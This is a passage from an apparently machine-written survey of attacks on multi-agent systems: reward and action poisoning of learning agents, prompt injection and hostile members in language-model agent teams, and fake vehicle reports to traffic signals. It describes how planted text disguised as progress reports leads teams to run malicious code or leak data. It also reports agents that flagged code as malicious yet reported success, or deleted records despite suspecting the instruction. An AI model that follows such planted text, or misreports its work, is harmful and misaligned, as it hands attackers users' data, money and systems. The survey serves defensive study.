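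An attacker who can show the agents any reward can always succeed, for instance by attaching a huge penalty to every choice except the one it wants. But rewards far outside the normal range are easy to detect. If the altered rewards must stay within that range, an attack that changes only rewards can fail, because it doesn't change which state an action leads to. In the second counterexample, defecting together gives an immediate reward of 0.2 and usually leads to a state where defecting gives 0.1. Any other choice usually leads to a state where defecting gives 0.9. An agent that follows the attacker's target receives an expected total of 0.38 over the two steps. An agent that departs from it in the first step can expect 0.82 in the second, even if the attacker cuts its first reward to zero.

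They also gave conditions under which each kind of attack works. In the limits below, n is the number of agents and R is the agents' regret, the extra reward an agent would have earned by playing the best single policy throughout. For a competent learner, R grows more slowly than T.

| What the attacker alters | Condition | Upper limit on the expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | In every state, some combination of actions is worse than the target for every agent, by at least Δ | 2n³R/Δ |
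| Rewards only, within the normal range | The target's reward is high enough to allow a deduction larger than anything an agent could gain later by departing from it, with a margin η left over | n²R/η |
| Both | Every agent earns at least r, a positive amount, at every step of the target policy | 2nR/r |

The limit for actions also requires the gaps at earlier steps to be at least as large as all the later gaps combined.

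When an agent departs from the target, the attack on actions replaces everyone's actions with either the target actions or, as a punishment, the bad combination. The more agents comply, the more likely the attacker is to impose the target actions. In the game with A and B, the bad combination is one agent playing A and the other B, which gives no reward. If one agent departs from B, the attacker imposes B on both with probability 3/4 and the bad combination otherwise, so each gets an average reward of 3. If both depart, the probability falls to 1/2 and the average reward to 2. Choosing B therefore gives an agent 1 more on average, whatever the other does, and neither agent ever receives the reward of 10.

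The condition for rewards is hard to meet in long tasks. With ten steps to go and rewards that cannot exceed 1, the highest and lowest rewards in the whole game can differ by at most about 0.1. Liu and Lai acknowledge that both conditions for single attacks may be too strict to hold in practice.

The mixed attack is simpler. Whenever an agent departs from the target policy, the attacker replaces its action with the target action and shows it a reward of zero. Departing then has the same effect on the environment as following the target, but always earns less. The attacker needs to know the target policy, but nothing about the environment or the agents' learning algorithm. In the game with A and B, with rewards rescaled so that 10 becomes 1, r is 0.4. If regret grows like the square root of T, the limit on the cost is 10,000 over a million steps and 100,000 over a hundred million, or 0.01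 and 0.001 per step. The limit rises as r falls, so it gives little assurance to an attacker who wants the agents to earn almost nothing.

An attacker may know what it wants but not which policy would achieve it. In Liu and Lai's method, such an attacker first explores by overriding the agents' actions to find out which policy works best for it, and then applies the mixed attack. They tested this on three simulated robots that collect empty cans. The attacker wanted either to maximise the first robot's reward or to minimise the other two robots' rewards. Over ten million rounds, the attack did nearly as well as one that knew the right policy from the start.

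All of this assumes that the attacker has a lot of access. An attacker who can override every action already controls the agents. Teaching them helps mainly because they then do what the attacker wants without further overrides.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether an attacker who can change only a single learner's rewards can teach it a target policy with little tampering. The test applies when rewards and the chances of reaching each next state are linear functions of known features. It keeps the rewards on the target policy's path fixed and finds the largest margin by which changing other rewards can make the target look better than every alternative. If that margin is positive, the attack can succeed with tampering that grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. Otherwise, the tampering needed grows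 in proportion to the number of episodes, even if the learner has no special defence.

Some environments resist this attack without any added defense, because a learner that judges actions by their features cannot be taught that two very similar actions have very different rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also applied the test to linear approximations of more complicated environments. The environments it classed as vulnerable were markedly easier to poison, but the guarantee applies only to the approximations.

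### Poisoned training records

Agents can also learn entirely from a fixed set of records, so an attacker needs access only once, before training. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who changes the recorded rewards as little as possible while making the target action each agent's best choice, whatever the others do. The attacker assumes only that agents avoid any action that is always worse than another.

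For each agent and each combination of the others' actions, the attacker has to close what Wu, McMahan and colleagues call the dominance gap. If the agents take the records at face value, the gap is

d = max(0, best reward from any other action − reward from the target action + margin)

In the game with A and B, the gap is 10 − 0 + 1 = 11 when the other agent plays A, and zero when it plays B, because 0 − 4 + 1 is negative. If the records contain each of the four combinations 100 times, the total change is 100 × (11 + 11), or 2,200 points. For longer tasks, the attacker works backwards from the last step and can find the set of changes with the smallest total using a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

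More careful learners allow for error in the records. If they treat each average reward as uncertain by 2 points either way, the attacker has to add 4 to the comparison. The gap becomes 15 when the other agent plays A and 1 when it plays B, a case that previously needed no change. More data reduces the uncertainty but gives the attacker more records to change. The records must also cover every combination of actions in every state, because otherwise the attack cannot be guaranteed to work on some learners.

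Attacking the agents together can require much less tampering with their training data than attacking each one separately. Wu, McMahan and colleagues give a game in which action 1 is already best for both agents, whatever the other does. An agent that looks only at its own actions and rewards sees that action 1 earned 3 or 1 and action 2 earned 2 or 0. If the data contain more of the 1s and 2s, action 2 may seem better. An attacker who treats the agents separately would alter the data to correct this, although agents that can see each other's actions would need no correction.

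But the amount the attacker must change can grow exponentially with the number of agents. In the worst games, the attacker has to close a gap for each of n agents against every combination of the others' actions. With two actions each, that means 4 gaps for two agents, 5,120 for ten and about 10.5 million for twenty. The attacker has to change this much because it assumes so little about the learners. Making the target only a Nash equilibrium can require far less change, and none in the game with A and B, but the agents might then settle on A instead.

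More recent research has extended poisoning to other kinds of training data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) covers attacks on the recorded human preferences that developers use to train language models. It also cites work on federated learning, in which participants train separately and combine their results. An attacker can exploit both the learning and the way the results are combined.

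### Computing the best attack and the best defence

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* proves that an attacker can compute the best attack on a fixed policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof divides each step into four moments, at which the attacker may replace the state, the observation, the action or the reward. At each moment, the attacker only needs to remember what has happened since the step began, so its problem is only somewhat larger than the agents' own and can be solved in that time. To steer the agents towards a target policy, the attacker scores a point whenever their action matches that policy.

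The result also covers several victims, by treating their combined actions as those of one large agent. But each added agent multiplies the number of combinations, so a polynomial-time computation can still take a long time. For example, ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million combinations.

The defender needs the policy that does best against the attacker's best reply to it. Finding it is NP-hard in general when the attacker can falsify observations, because false observations hide the true state. If the attacker cannot falsify observations and the agents see the full state, they can compute the best defence in polynomial time for tasks of a fixed length. They work backwards from the last step, choosing at each step the action that does best against the attacker's best reply. With several victims, the best defence may require them to coordinate their choices.

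In a small test, an agent had 20 steps to cross a 10×10 grid and lost 20 points each time it entered a lava square. An attacker could interfere in only two regions of the grid. The agent scored 3 without an attack, −100 when the attacker falsified its observations, and −160 when the attacker replaced its actions. The best defence was to take a path between the two regions, which still scored 3. This worked because the agent knew where the regions were and a safe path existed.

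### Driving agents through corrupted links

Even agents that are not learning can be steered if they coordinate by exchanging messages. Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigation and Resiliency of Multi-Agent Systems Subject to Malicious Cyber Attacks*, studied agents that follow fixed control rules and adjust to their neighbours until they all agree, as drones might agree on a heading. The attacker replaces every message that reaches some of the agents. The remaining agents, called followers, receive genuine messages, but some of these come from agents that the attacker is driving. The followers move according to

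ẋ_f = A_f x_f + A_fa x_a

where x_f is the state of the followers, ẋ_f its rate of change, and x_a the state of the attacked agents. The matrix A_f describes how the followers affect themselves and one another, and A_fa how the attacked agents affect them. The attacker uses x_a as a steering wheel.

The followers are controllable if the attacker can bring them from a starting state of zero to any other state in any given time. With one technical assumption about the network, this is possible exactly when three conditions hold:

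- False messages can drive each attacked agent to any state.
- The network carries enough influence from the attacked agents to move the followers in every independent direction.
- The agents' own control rules let the followers respond fully to that influence.

In a simulated network of six agents, an attacker who corrupted the links into three of them could steer the other three. The attacker either spread the agents apart or moved the whole group to a new agreement. Attacking agent 4 gave no control over the other agents, because none of them received information from it. The attacker also could not set the states of all six agents independently.

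Taheri and colleagues turned the network condition into an index of how much control over the followers an attacker gains by attacking each agent. A defender could use it to decide which links to protect first. The conditions show that suitable false messages exist, but the paper does not solve the problem of finding them. The analysis also assumes linear control rules, which real drones follow only approximately.

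### Averaging without the extremes

Agents that average each other's values can protect themselves by discarding extreme ones. An agent that expects at most H hostile members drops the H highest and H lowest values before averaging. Any hostile value that remains lies between honest ones.

With H set to 1, the warehouse robots would drop 2 and 10 and average 3, 4 and 5 to get 4. In the next round, the four honest robots would all send 4 and the hostile one would still send 10, so the honest robots would stay at 4. The honest estimates averaged 3.5, so the attack would shift the result slightly but not move it to 10. The robots would also discard the honest estimate of 2, which could matter if that robot had seen a problem the others missed.

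Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that a method of this kind tolerates up to H hostile members if the network is (2H + 1)-robust. A network is (2H + 1)-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member that listens to at least 2H + 1 agents outside that group. If every agent listens to every other, tolerating one hostile member takes at least five agents, and tolerating two takes at least nine. The five-agent network in the earlier grid simulation would just meet the requirement for one hostile member.

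Simple trimming can fail when agents exchange several numbers at once, such as the coefficients of a reward estimate. A hostile agent can keep each coefficient within the accepted range while choosing a combination that gives a bad estimate. In one example with three honest agents and one hostile one, which is one agent fewer than the guarantee requires, trimming each coefficient separately produced a reward estimate higher than any honest agent's actual reward in that state.

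Figura, Lin and colleagues therefore have each agent convert a neighbour's coefficients into a single number, the error the neighbour seems to have found in its estimate at the current step. The agent trims and averages these numbers instead of the coefficients. A hostile agent can then influence only one number at a time, and the network doesn't need more connections as the number of coefficients grows. In the same example, this avoided the overestimate.

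The guarantee limits the damage but doesn't remove it. The honest agents' estimates stay within bounds, and their policies come close to a local optimum for the honest agents, provided that the hostile agents' behaviour eventually settles. Trimming also can't control a hostile robot's physical actions. If the robot parks in the north aisle, the others can at best learn to go round it.

Trimming, like some other message filters, fails if the attacker corrupts every message that reaches an agent, as in Taheri and colleagues' attack. It also wouldn't stop Liu and Lai's attacker, because altered rewards can give every honest agent the same false estimate. Wu, McMahan and colleagues knew of no defence against reward poisoning for several agents that learn from records, and Liu and Lai left defences against their attack to future work.

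## Taking over a team of language-model agents

Language models can work in teams, as warehouse robots do, but they coordinate in ordinary sentences. In a typical team, one model acts as manager. It splits the user's request into parts and gives each part to an agent with a particular job, such as reading web pages, writing code, running code or sending mail. The manager reads what the agents send back and decides which should act next. Programmers often build these teams with frameworks such as AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, which supply the roles and carry the messages.

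Suppose a small company uses a team of language-model agents for its paperwork, and the owner asks it to summarise a supplier's invoice. Whoever wrote the invoice has no access to the company's computers, but the team will read what they wrote. That may be enough for prompt injection, in which a model follows planted text as if it were an instruction.

### How planted text passes between agents

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and can confuse the two. In a team, an attacker's instructions in an invoice can affect agents that never open it. Those agents see only another agent's report, which they treat as reliable because they could not do their own tasks otherwise.

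*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of message within a team. Some messages carry content, such as the text of a document, while others report on the work itself, such as progress updates and error reports. The manager uses these reports to choose the next step. The paper's attack plants content that looks like a report. The agent that reads it passes it on, and the manager changes the plan accordingly. In computer security this is a "confused deputy" problem, where someone without authority tricks a program that has authority into using it for them.

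An attacker can take over a team even if none of its agents is hostile or badly trained. When the researchers openly asked teams running on OpenAI's GPT-4o to run malicious code, the teams refused 72% of the time and never ran it. But when a CrewAI team running on the same model opened a planted web page, it ran the malicious code in 62% of trials. Three older kinds of prompt injection, which address the model directly, almost never worked.

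In one trial, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote one itself, with a warning not to run it, and a third agent ran it. In other trials, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and put warnings in it, but reported success to the manager, which ordered it to run the code. These trials illustrate Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' point that safe agents can form an unsafe team.

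### Running the attacker's commands

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. CrewAI ran only on the OpenAI models. The researchers used two wordings of the user's request and three versions of the planted text, with ten trials of each combination, so each result for one model in one layout comes from 60 trials. An attack succeeded if the team tried to run the attacker's program, which the researchers intercepted.

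The reported average success rates for a planted web page range from 45% to 64%, depending on the layout. However, the averages for AutoGen do not match the results for individual models. In its three layouts, the individual web-page results average 67%, 70% and 77%, which the paper lists as the averages for planted local files, and the local-file results average to the figures listed for web pages. One set is probably mislabeled. Either way, the attack worked more often than not in every AutoGen layout. The model could matter more than the layout. In MetaGPT, the web-page attack succeeded in 90% of trials with GPT-4o and 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

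*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 300 attack cases, 50 for each of six types of attack, against teams of four agents working in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. In the cases with planted text, the attack succeeded if an agent used a harmful simulated tool that the text named. On average across the ten models, these attacks succeeded in 27.4% of cases when a central manager ran an AutoGen team, and in 56.4% when the agents took turns in a fixed order.

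Attacks written into the user's own request succeeded even more often, around 80% of the time in some layouts. They require more access, because the attacker has to alter that request.

An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACIARENA*, assume that the attacker has already compromised one agent, through what it reads, its standing instructions or the messages it exchanges. Their 1,356 test cases pair 28 attacks with problems in mathematics, coding, science and medicine, and they sort the attacks by objective. Hijacking makes the team do something the user did not ask for, disruption makes it fail the task, and exfiltration makes it reveal private data. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B in six team designs. With GPT-4o-mini on coding tasks, the results were:

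| Team design | Tasks solved with no attack | Hijacking succeeds | Disruption succeeds | Data leak succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | 14% | 20% | 59% | 26% |
| AutoGen | 51% | 81% | 91% | 78% |
| AgentVerse | 58% | 48% | 46% | 80% |
| MetaGPT | 51% | 100% | 89% | 80% |
| Self Consistency | 53% | 95% | 77% | 80% |
| LLM Debate | 54% | 100% | 87% | 80% |

CAMEL looks safest, but it solved only 14% of the tasks when nobody was attacking it. An and colleagues suggest that it often fails to carry out the attacker's instructions for the same reason it fails to carry out the user's.

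Coding was much more dangerous than the other subjects. On mathematics problems, hijacking succeeded in only 7% to 28% of cases. Code can act on other systems, and a harmful line is easy to hide among many harmless ones. If the team also runs the code it writes, an attacker can turn text directly into actions.

### Leaking private data

To leak data, a team has to find it, gather it and send it out, and the attack can fail at any of these steps. Triedman and colleagues tested data leaks on CrewAI, the only one of their three frameworks that let agents draw on additional stores of user data. Success rates ranged from 3% to 65%, depending on which models served as the manager and the other agents and on whether the planted text was in a web page or a local file. Teams with the stronger model as manager leaked more on average, probably because it was better at multi-step tasks.

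In An and colleagues' coding tests, five of the six designs leaked data in about 80% of cases. Rates were lower outside coding. In science, they ranged from 11% to 41% for every design except CAMEL, which hardly leaked. Kavathekar and colleagues classify attacks by how the attacker gets in rather than by what the attacker wants, so they have no separate figure for leaks.

### Wrong answers and work that never ends

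Causing a wrong answer requires the least from an attacker, because the team only has to do its ordinary job badly. In An and colleagues' coding tests, one compromised agent cut the share of tasks that LLM Debate solved from 54% to 8%, even though agents in this design criticise one another's proposed answers. AgentVerse, which has a dedicated critic, fell from 58% to 35%. Larger models were no safer, and disruption succeeded more often against stronger models than weaker ones.

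The nearest equivalent in Kavathekar and colleagues' tests is a hostile team member that gives false or nonsensical answers or misuses its tools. This attack succeeded in 44% to 47% of cases, averaged over the models. Another attack, in which two agents with similar jobs deliberately contradict each other, succeeded in 10% of cases under a central manager and 23% when agents took turns. These rates count both unfinished tasks and harmful answers as successes, so they only partly measure how often a team fails to finish its task.

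An attacker can also try to keep a team busy indefinitely. An and colleagues tested an existing attack called CORBA, in which agents pass on an instruction that keeps generating more work and uses up computing resources. The attack succeeded almost every time with some combinations of roles and largely failed with others, even when the same agents could message one another. Triedman and colleagues did not test attacks that cause wrong answers or endless work.

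### Where the layout changes the result

In AutoGen, the layout had a large effect on planted text but much less on a hostile member. The averages below cover all ten of Kavathekar and colleagues' models:

| AutoGen layout | Planted text succeeds | Hostile member succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A central manager assigns the work | 27.4% | 43.6% |
| Agents take turns in a fixed order | 56.4% | 47.4% |
| Each agent chooses who goes next | 51.8% | 47.4% |

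A central manager keeps a plan and a record of progress, so it may detect that a stray instruction doesn't belong to the task. That would explain why it helps against planted text. It helps little against Triedman and colleagues' attack, which is disguised as the information the manager uses to revise its plan. Kavathekar and colleagues also warn that a central manager is a single point of failure.

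CrewAI teams scored higher for safety than AutoGen teams, which Kavathekar and colleagues attribute to CrewAI assigning tasks to agents in advance. But much of the difference comes from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which refused often in CrewAI. The six other models tested in both frameworks average about 31 points out of 100 in each when the team has a central manager. When the agents work in a fixed order, these models score about five points higher in CrewAI.

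The agents' roles matter as well as the connections between them. CAMEL and AgentVerse have the same number of agents, but their results differ widely. An and colleagues found that a critic generally made complex teams safer. A critic that sent messages in only one direction limited the spread of harmful text, while one that exchanged messages with many agents could help spread it.

### Screening messages

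The simplest defences try to stop a model from following planted text. An and colleagues tested several on coding tasks, including a detector that looks for suspicious wording and a method that repeats the user's task to the agents. The detector did little, because a message from a compromised agent can look like a normal one. Repeating the task worked much better in some cases. In MetaGPT, it cut the success rate of disruption attacks from 80% to zero, but raised that of data-leak attacks from 60% to 72%. The data-leak attacks hide their request inside the legitimate task, so repeating the task may also reinforce the request.

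An and colleagues' own defence, ACI-Sentinel, removes everything from an agent's output that the task doesn't need before the next agent sees it. The costs and benefits vary with the team:

| Team and defence | Tasks solved with no attack | Hijacking succeeds | Disruption succeeds | Data leak succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, no defence | 58% | 93% | 96% | 54% |
| AutoGen with ACI-Sentinel | 52% | 8% | 83% | 0.2% |
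| AgentVerse, no defence | 60% | 50% | 60% | 62% |
| AgentVerse with ACI-Sentinel | 62% | 12% | 74% | 9% |
| MetaGPT, no defence | 58% | 79% | 80% | 60% |
| MetaGPT with ACI-Sentinel | 44% | 0% | 7% | 10% |

It works well against added instructions, because the task doesn't need them. A wrong answer to the task itself is much harder to remove, and attempts to disrupt AgentVerse succeeded more often with this defence in place. Another defence, AGrail, uses an agent to check the others' actions. It cut hijacking of MetaGPT from 79% to 12%, but MetaGPT then solved only 7% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it. None of these defences is guaranteed to work.

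### A manager that combines several answers

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, November 2026) studies a manager that gives the same subtask to a group of agents and combines their answers. Some of these agents are hostile and can coordinate their answers. In the main tests, each group had ten agents, and two agents in one group were hostile. The agents ran on a mix of six models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, and the tests covered 500 tasks.

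The attacker writes false answers, tries them on a copy of the manager and improves the ones that come closest to working. When the attacker knew the honest answers, the manager's model and its method of combining answers, the attack caused a wrong final answer in up to 100% of tasks. An attacker who knew none of this still caused a wrong final answer in 61% of news tasks when the manager simply summarised the answers, and obtained one particular false answer in 49%.

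Wang and colleagues' defence, SecMAS, chooses one of the agents' answers instead of blending them. It converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and about 0 if the answers are unrelated. With m agents, of whom at most f are hostile, SecMAS adds up each answer's similarity to the m − f − 2 answers most like it, then picks the answer with the highest total.

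With m = 10 and f = 2, the method compares each answer with its six nearest neighbours. If honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, each scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. Two identical hostile answers have a similarity of 1 to each other and perhaps 0.4 to the honest ones, so each scores 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3. The method resembles the warehouse robots' defence of discarding extreme values, but it compares whole answers instead of trimming one number at a time.

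In the tests, SecMAS kept the attack's success rate at or below 2%, even when the attacker knew exactly how the defense worked. It still worked well when three of the ten agents were hostile. The protection failed when the designer set f to 1 but two agents were hostile.

Wang and colleagues also proved a guarantee. Suppose every honest answer has a similarity of more than 1 − ε to the correct one. The answer that SecMAS picks then has a similarity to the correct one of more than

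1 − C²ε, where C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1))

For ten agents with f = 2, C² is about 10.2. If honest answers have a similarity of 0.95, the guarantee is only that the chosen answer's similarity exceeds 0.49, and if they have a similarity of 0.9, the guarantee is useless. Wang and colleagues recommend setting f to 4 as a precaution when the number of hostile agents is unknown, which raises C² to 25. In their tests, the final answers had an average similarity to the correct ones of only about 0.78 even without an attack. If answers to subtasks are no closer than that, the guarantee is useless and only the experiments support SecMAS.

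The guarantee also concerns similarity of meaning, not correctness. SecMAS may treat two payment instructions as almost identical when they differ in one digit of an account number. In the tests where the attacker wanted a particular false answer, the researchers chose one that differed substantially from the truth, so these tests give little evidence about small but harmful changes.

SecMAS did not measurably reduce the quality of the team's work compared with other ways of combining answers. But it needs several agents to do each subtask, and ten agents cost roughly ten times as much to run as one. With one agent per subtask, SecMAS has no other answers to compare, and the attack succeeded every time.

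### A chain of delegation

Some teams have no manager. Each agent does the part of the task it can, chooses another agent for the rest and passes along the results so far. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, November 2026) studies what one hostile agent can do in such a chain. The experiments used teams of four agents and puzzles whose clues were divided among the members, with 20 tasks and five trials of each. The agents ran on gpt-6.1-sol or the open model Qwen3.8-27B.

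A hostile agent can act only if the task reaches it. With gpt-6.1-sol, the task reached it in about 70% of trials. Among those tasks that the team would otherwise have solved, the hostile agent made the team fail on 100% when it returned a false answer itself and on 86% when it got another agent to return one. Giving a false intermediate result made the team fail on only 46%, because later agents could still recover.

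The hostile agent could waste time by sending the task back and forth or by appointing itself coordinator so that all work had to pass through it. With gpt-6.1-sol, either method made the task change hands about twelve times as often and take more than twice as long. Padding the task with extra text made the agents read 7.7 times as much. The team still gave the right answer in roughly 80% of trials, compared with 91% without an attack, so these attacks mostly made the work slower and more expensive rather than preventing it.

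Agents also store records of earlier tasks. When a hostile colleague asked for the records relevant to the current task, agents running on gpt-6.1-sol gave up almost all of them, scoring 94% on a measure of matching text. Agents running on Qwen scored 55%, mainly because they refused more often. But the gpt-6.1-sol agents revealed almost none of their standing instructions, while the Qwen agents revealed about a third.

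Laws and colleagues' defence makes every step traceable. Each agent signs its message with a secret key and includes a hash, a short code computed from the text of the previous message. If someone changed an earlier message, its hash would no longer match the one in the next message. The user signs the original task along with a deadline and a list of permitted agents. Each agent that receives the task can check the whole record before it continues.

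This guarantees that an attacker cannot forge an honest agent's message or alter the history that agent signed without breaking standard cryptography. If a task misses its deadline, at least one of the two agents at the last recorded handover is hostile. These guarantees hold as long as hostile agents do not cooperate and messages between honest agents arrive intact and on time. They do not ensure that an answer is true, since a hostile agent can sign a false one.

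A language model acts as auditor, reading the record and naming the agent it thinks is responsible. Together, the checks and the auditor identified the hostile agent in 98% of attacks, although for four of the thirteen attack types they could only narrow the blame to a pair. During the work, the agents caught only those four types, which include rewriting and padding the task. For the other nine, the auditor named the hostile agent only after the data had leaked or the user had received the wrong answer. The researchers also told the auditor that an attack had happened, so the 98% doesn't measure how often it would blame an honest agent for a mistake.

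The defence slows useful work very little. The signatures and checks take milliseconds in tasks that last about 45 seconds or more, and an audit adds about three seconds.

### Laboratory teams and products in use

All of these success rates come from lab experiments. Triedman and colleagues attacked no live services, and Kavathekar and colleagues' harmful tools only imitated real ones. The rates measure how often an attack works once a team has read planted text or admitted a hostile member, so they are no basis for estimating how many customers have lost money or data this way.

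Researchers have also attacked commercial products, and Triedman and colleagues cite two examples from 2024. RoyChowdhury and colleagues manipulated the answers of Microsoft's Copilot, causing it to give false information and reveal confidential data. Walker demonstrated an attack on Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a computer. These cases show that the weakness exists outside research frameworks, but they are demonstrations, and they involve assistants rather than teams. A documented incident would need a real attacker, a customer who was harmed, and an attack on the agents themselves, rather than criminals using language models as tools against someone else, such as a water utility.

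Triedman and colleagues' rates are for models from 2024, and a newer model might resist the same planted text. The November 2026 papers show that newer models are still vulnerable, though those papers test hostile fellow agents rather than planted web pages.

### Permissions set the limit of the harm

Kavathekar and colleagues count any use of a harmful tool as a successful attack, so posting a silly headline would count the same as deleting a school's quiz records. In one of their cases, an agent deleted all of a school's quiz records after noting that the instruction to do so might be malicious.

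In the company with the planted invoice, the attacker's text and the agents could stay the same while the possible harm grew with each new permission:

| What the team may do | What the planted invoice could cause |
|---|---|
| Read the invoice and write a summary | The summary gives the wrong amount |
| Also read the mailbox and send mail | The team sends private letters to the attacker |
| Also run programs on the owner's computer | The attacker can reach any file that the agents can |
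| Also make payments | The team empties the company's account |

Triedman and colleagues' experiments support this. On an ordinary computer, running the attacker's program could give the attacker control of the machine. Many teams instead run inside a container, which separates their programs from the rest of the computer. A container limits the damage to the machine, but the attacker can still reach whatever the owner puts inside it, including the passwords, calendars or mail the team needs to do its job. The researchers therefore tested data theft separately.

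Dividing the permissions among the agents may not help much. The owner might limit the reading agent to reading and let another agent, which never opens outside documents, make payments. But if the payment agent acts on what the manager tells it, and the manager acts on what the reader tells it, the invoice can still trigger a payment. The owner has to consider what the team can do as a whole, including everything one agent can get another to do.

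Some defences block this attack by fixing the plan before any agent reads outside material. If the plan is to read the invoice and write a summary, nothing in the invoice can add a payment. Laws and colleagues point out that such defences need a trusted central controller, which a chain of independent agents doesn't have. A fixed plan also prevents the team from adapting when something unexpected happens, and according to Triedman and colleagues, the ability to adapt is much of what makes these teams useful. The owner could instead approve each payment, which would protect the account as long as they checked the details but leave them with more of the work.

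Permissions do not limit what people do with the team's answers. If the owner trusts a false summary and pays the wrong amount by hand, the money is gone even though the team could only read and write. Similarly, a doctor who acts on a false summary of a patient's medication can harm the patient.

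## False reports to a learning traffic signal

Some traffic signals use radio reports from vehicles to determine which road gets the green light. Like the text in the planted invoice, these reports come from outsiders, and a false one can change what the signal does. An attacker may want to delay everyone at the junction or only to get through it faster. Researchers have studied both kinds of attack in traffic simulators.

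### How the signal learns

A learning traffic signal observes the traffic, chooses which lights turn green and learns from a reward, whereas a fixed-time signal repeats the same timetable regardless of traffic. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) trained a learning signal in a simulation of a real four-way junction in Cologne.

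Every ten seconds, the signal receives two numbers for each of eight incoming lanes: how many vehicles are queuing and how long the first has waited. It then picks one of eight phases, which are sets of green lights that can be on together without sending vehicles into each other's path. If the phase changes, three of the next ten seconds are yellow, so switching costs time. The reward for each choice is

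r = (W₀ − W₁)/200 + (Q₀ − Q₁)/40

where W is the total waiting time of the first vehicles in the queues, in seconds, and Q is the total number of vehicles queuing. The subscript 0 means before the ten seconds and 1 means after. If W falls from 300 to 200 and Q from 30 to 26, the signal earns 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the queues grow, it loses points.

Saleh and colleagues froze the policy after training. With no attack, vehicles waited 5.3 seconds on average, compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed-time signal at the same junction.

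A network of learning traffic signals is a multi-agent system. Each agent controls one junction, and the traffic it releases soon arrives at the next, so its choices change what its neighbours observe. In some designs, neighbouring signals also send each other information.

### Why vehicle reports are a weak point

A signal can count vehicles with cameras or with detectors buried in the road. It can also use radio messages from connected vehicles, which broadcast their position and speed. These messages typically reach a signal from about 300 metres away, while traffic cameras detect vehicles reliably only within about 100 metres.

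Digital signatures protect these messages from forgery, but an attacker who controls the radio equipment in their own car can sign a false position with a genuine certificate. An attacker with several certificates can also pretend to be several vehicles, which is called a Sybil attack.

An attacker who doesn't know how the signal makes its decisions can train an imitation of it, as in other black-box attacks. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal* (2020), the attacker trains the imitation on messages that vehicles and signals broadcast publicly.

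### Inventing a queue at one junction

Saleh and colleagues gave their attacker much less access than that. The attacker watches one approach (one of the four roads into the junction) and sees which phase the signal chooses. They can only exaggerate the queue on that approach, and can't hide real vehicles or change the data the signal receives about the other roads.

The attack budget limits how many vehicles the attacker can invent in each of the approach's two lanes. The attacker needs either several false identities or control of a device that reports the whole approach's queue. Saleh and colleagues do not assume that one authenticated car could report itself as twenty.

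With ten invented vehicles per lane, the average wait rose from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds, and with twenty it rose to 27.2. The delay fell almost entirely on other people. At ten vehicles per lane, the average wait on the attacker's approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other three approaches it rose from 3.2 to 14.8. (The overall average is higher than either figure because it covers every vehicle in the simulation, not just those in the eight lanes at the signal.)

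The signal gave green time to vehicles that did not exist. The attacker's approach to the intersection had a green light 46% of the time without an attack, 66% with ten invented vehicles per lane and 72% with twenty. The signal also changed phase less often, so extra yellow time can't explain the delay.

The attack still worked when Saleh and colleagues raised or lowered the amount of traffic by 20%. It also worked on five other signals trained in the same way. But ten invented vehicles per lane raised the average wait at those signals to only 11.9 seconds, so the signal in the main experiment was one of the more vulnerable ones.

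Even a 27-second delay at one junction is not gridlock, which occurs when queues block the junctions behind them. The simulation covered only one junction, so it could not show whether the queues would have reached another.

### Disruption and private gain

Saleh and colleagues wrote down a disruptive objective and a selfish one. In both, the attacker first trains an imitation of the signal, then uses it to choose a false report. Let o be the attacker's honest view of their own approach, δ the invented vehicles, and p(a | o + δ) the probability that the imitation gives to phase a after the false report. The disruptive attacker solves

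maximise −log p(a₀ | o + δ)

where a₀ is the phase that the imitation would have chosen after an honest report. The attacker wants any other phase. The selfish attacker solves

maximise log Σ p(a | o + δ)

where the sum covers only the phases that give the attacker's approach a green light. Both attackers are subject to the same limit, 0 ≤ δ ≤ ε for each of their two lanes.

Suppose that after an honest report, the imitation gives a probability of 0.7 to a phase for the crossing road and 0.2 to the phases that serve the attacker. Reporting a false queue changes these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.6. This helps both the disruptive attacker, whose score rises from 0.36 to 1.20, and the selfish attacker, whose score rises from −1.61 to −0.51.

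Their aims conflict when the attacker's approach is already due for a green light. The disruptive attacker then wants the signal to choose something else, but exaggerating the queue on that approach is a poor way to make that happen. A disruptive attacker limited to this channel will mostly cause delays by giving their own road too much green. Saleh and colleagues say that the imitation lets an attacker choose between the two objectives, but they do not report separate delays for each, so it is unclear how much difference the choice makes.

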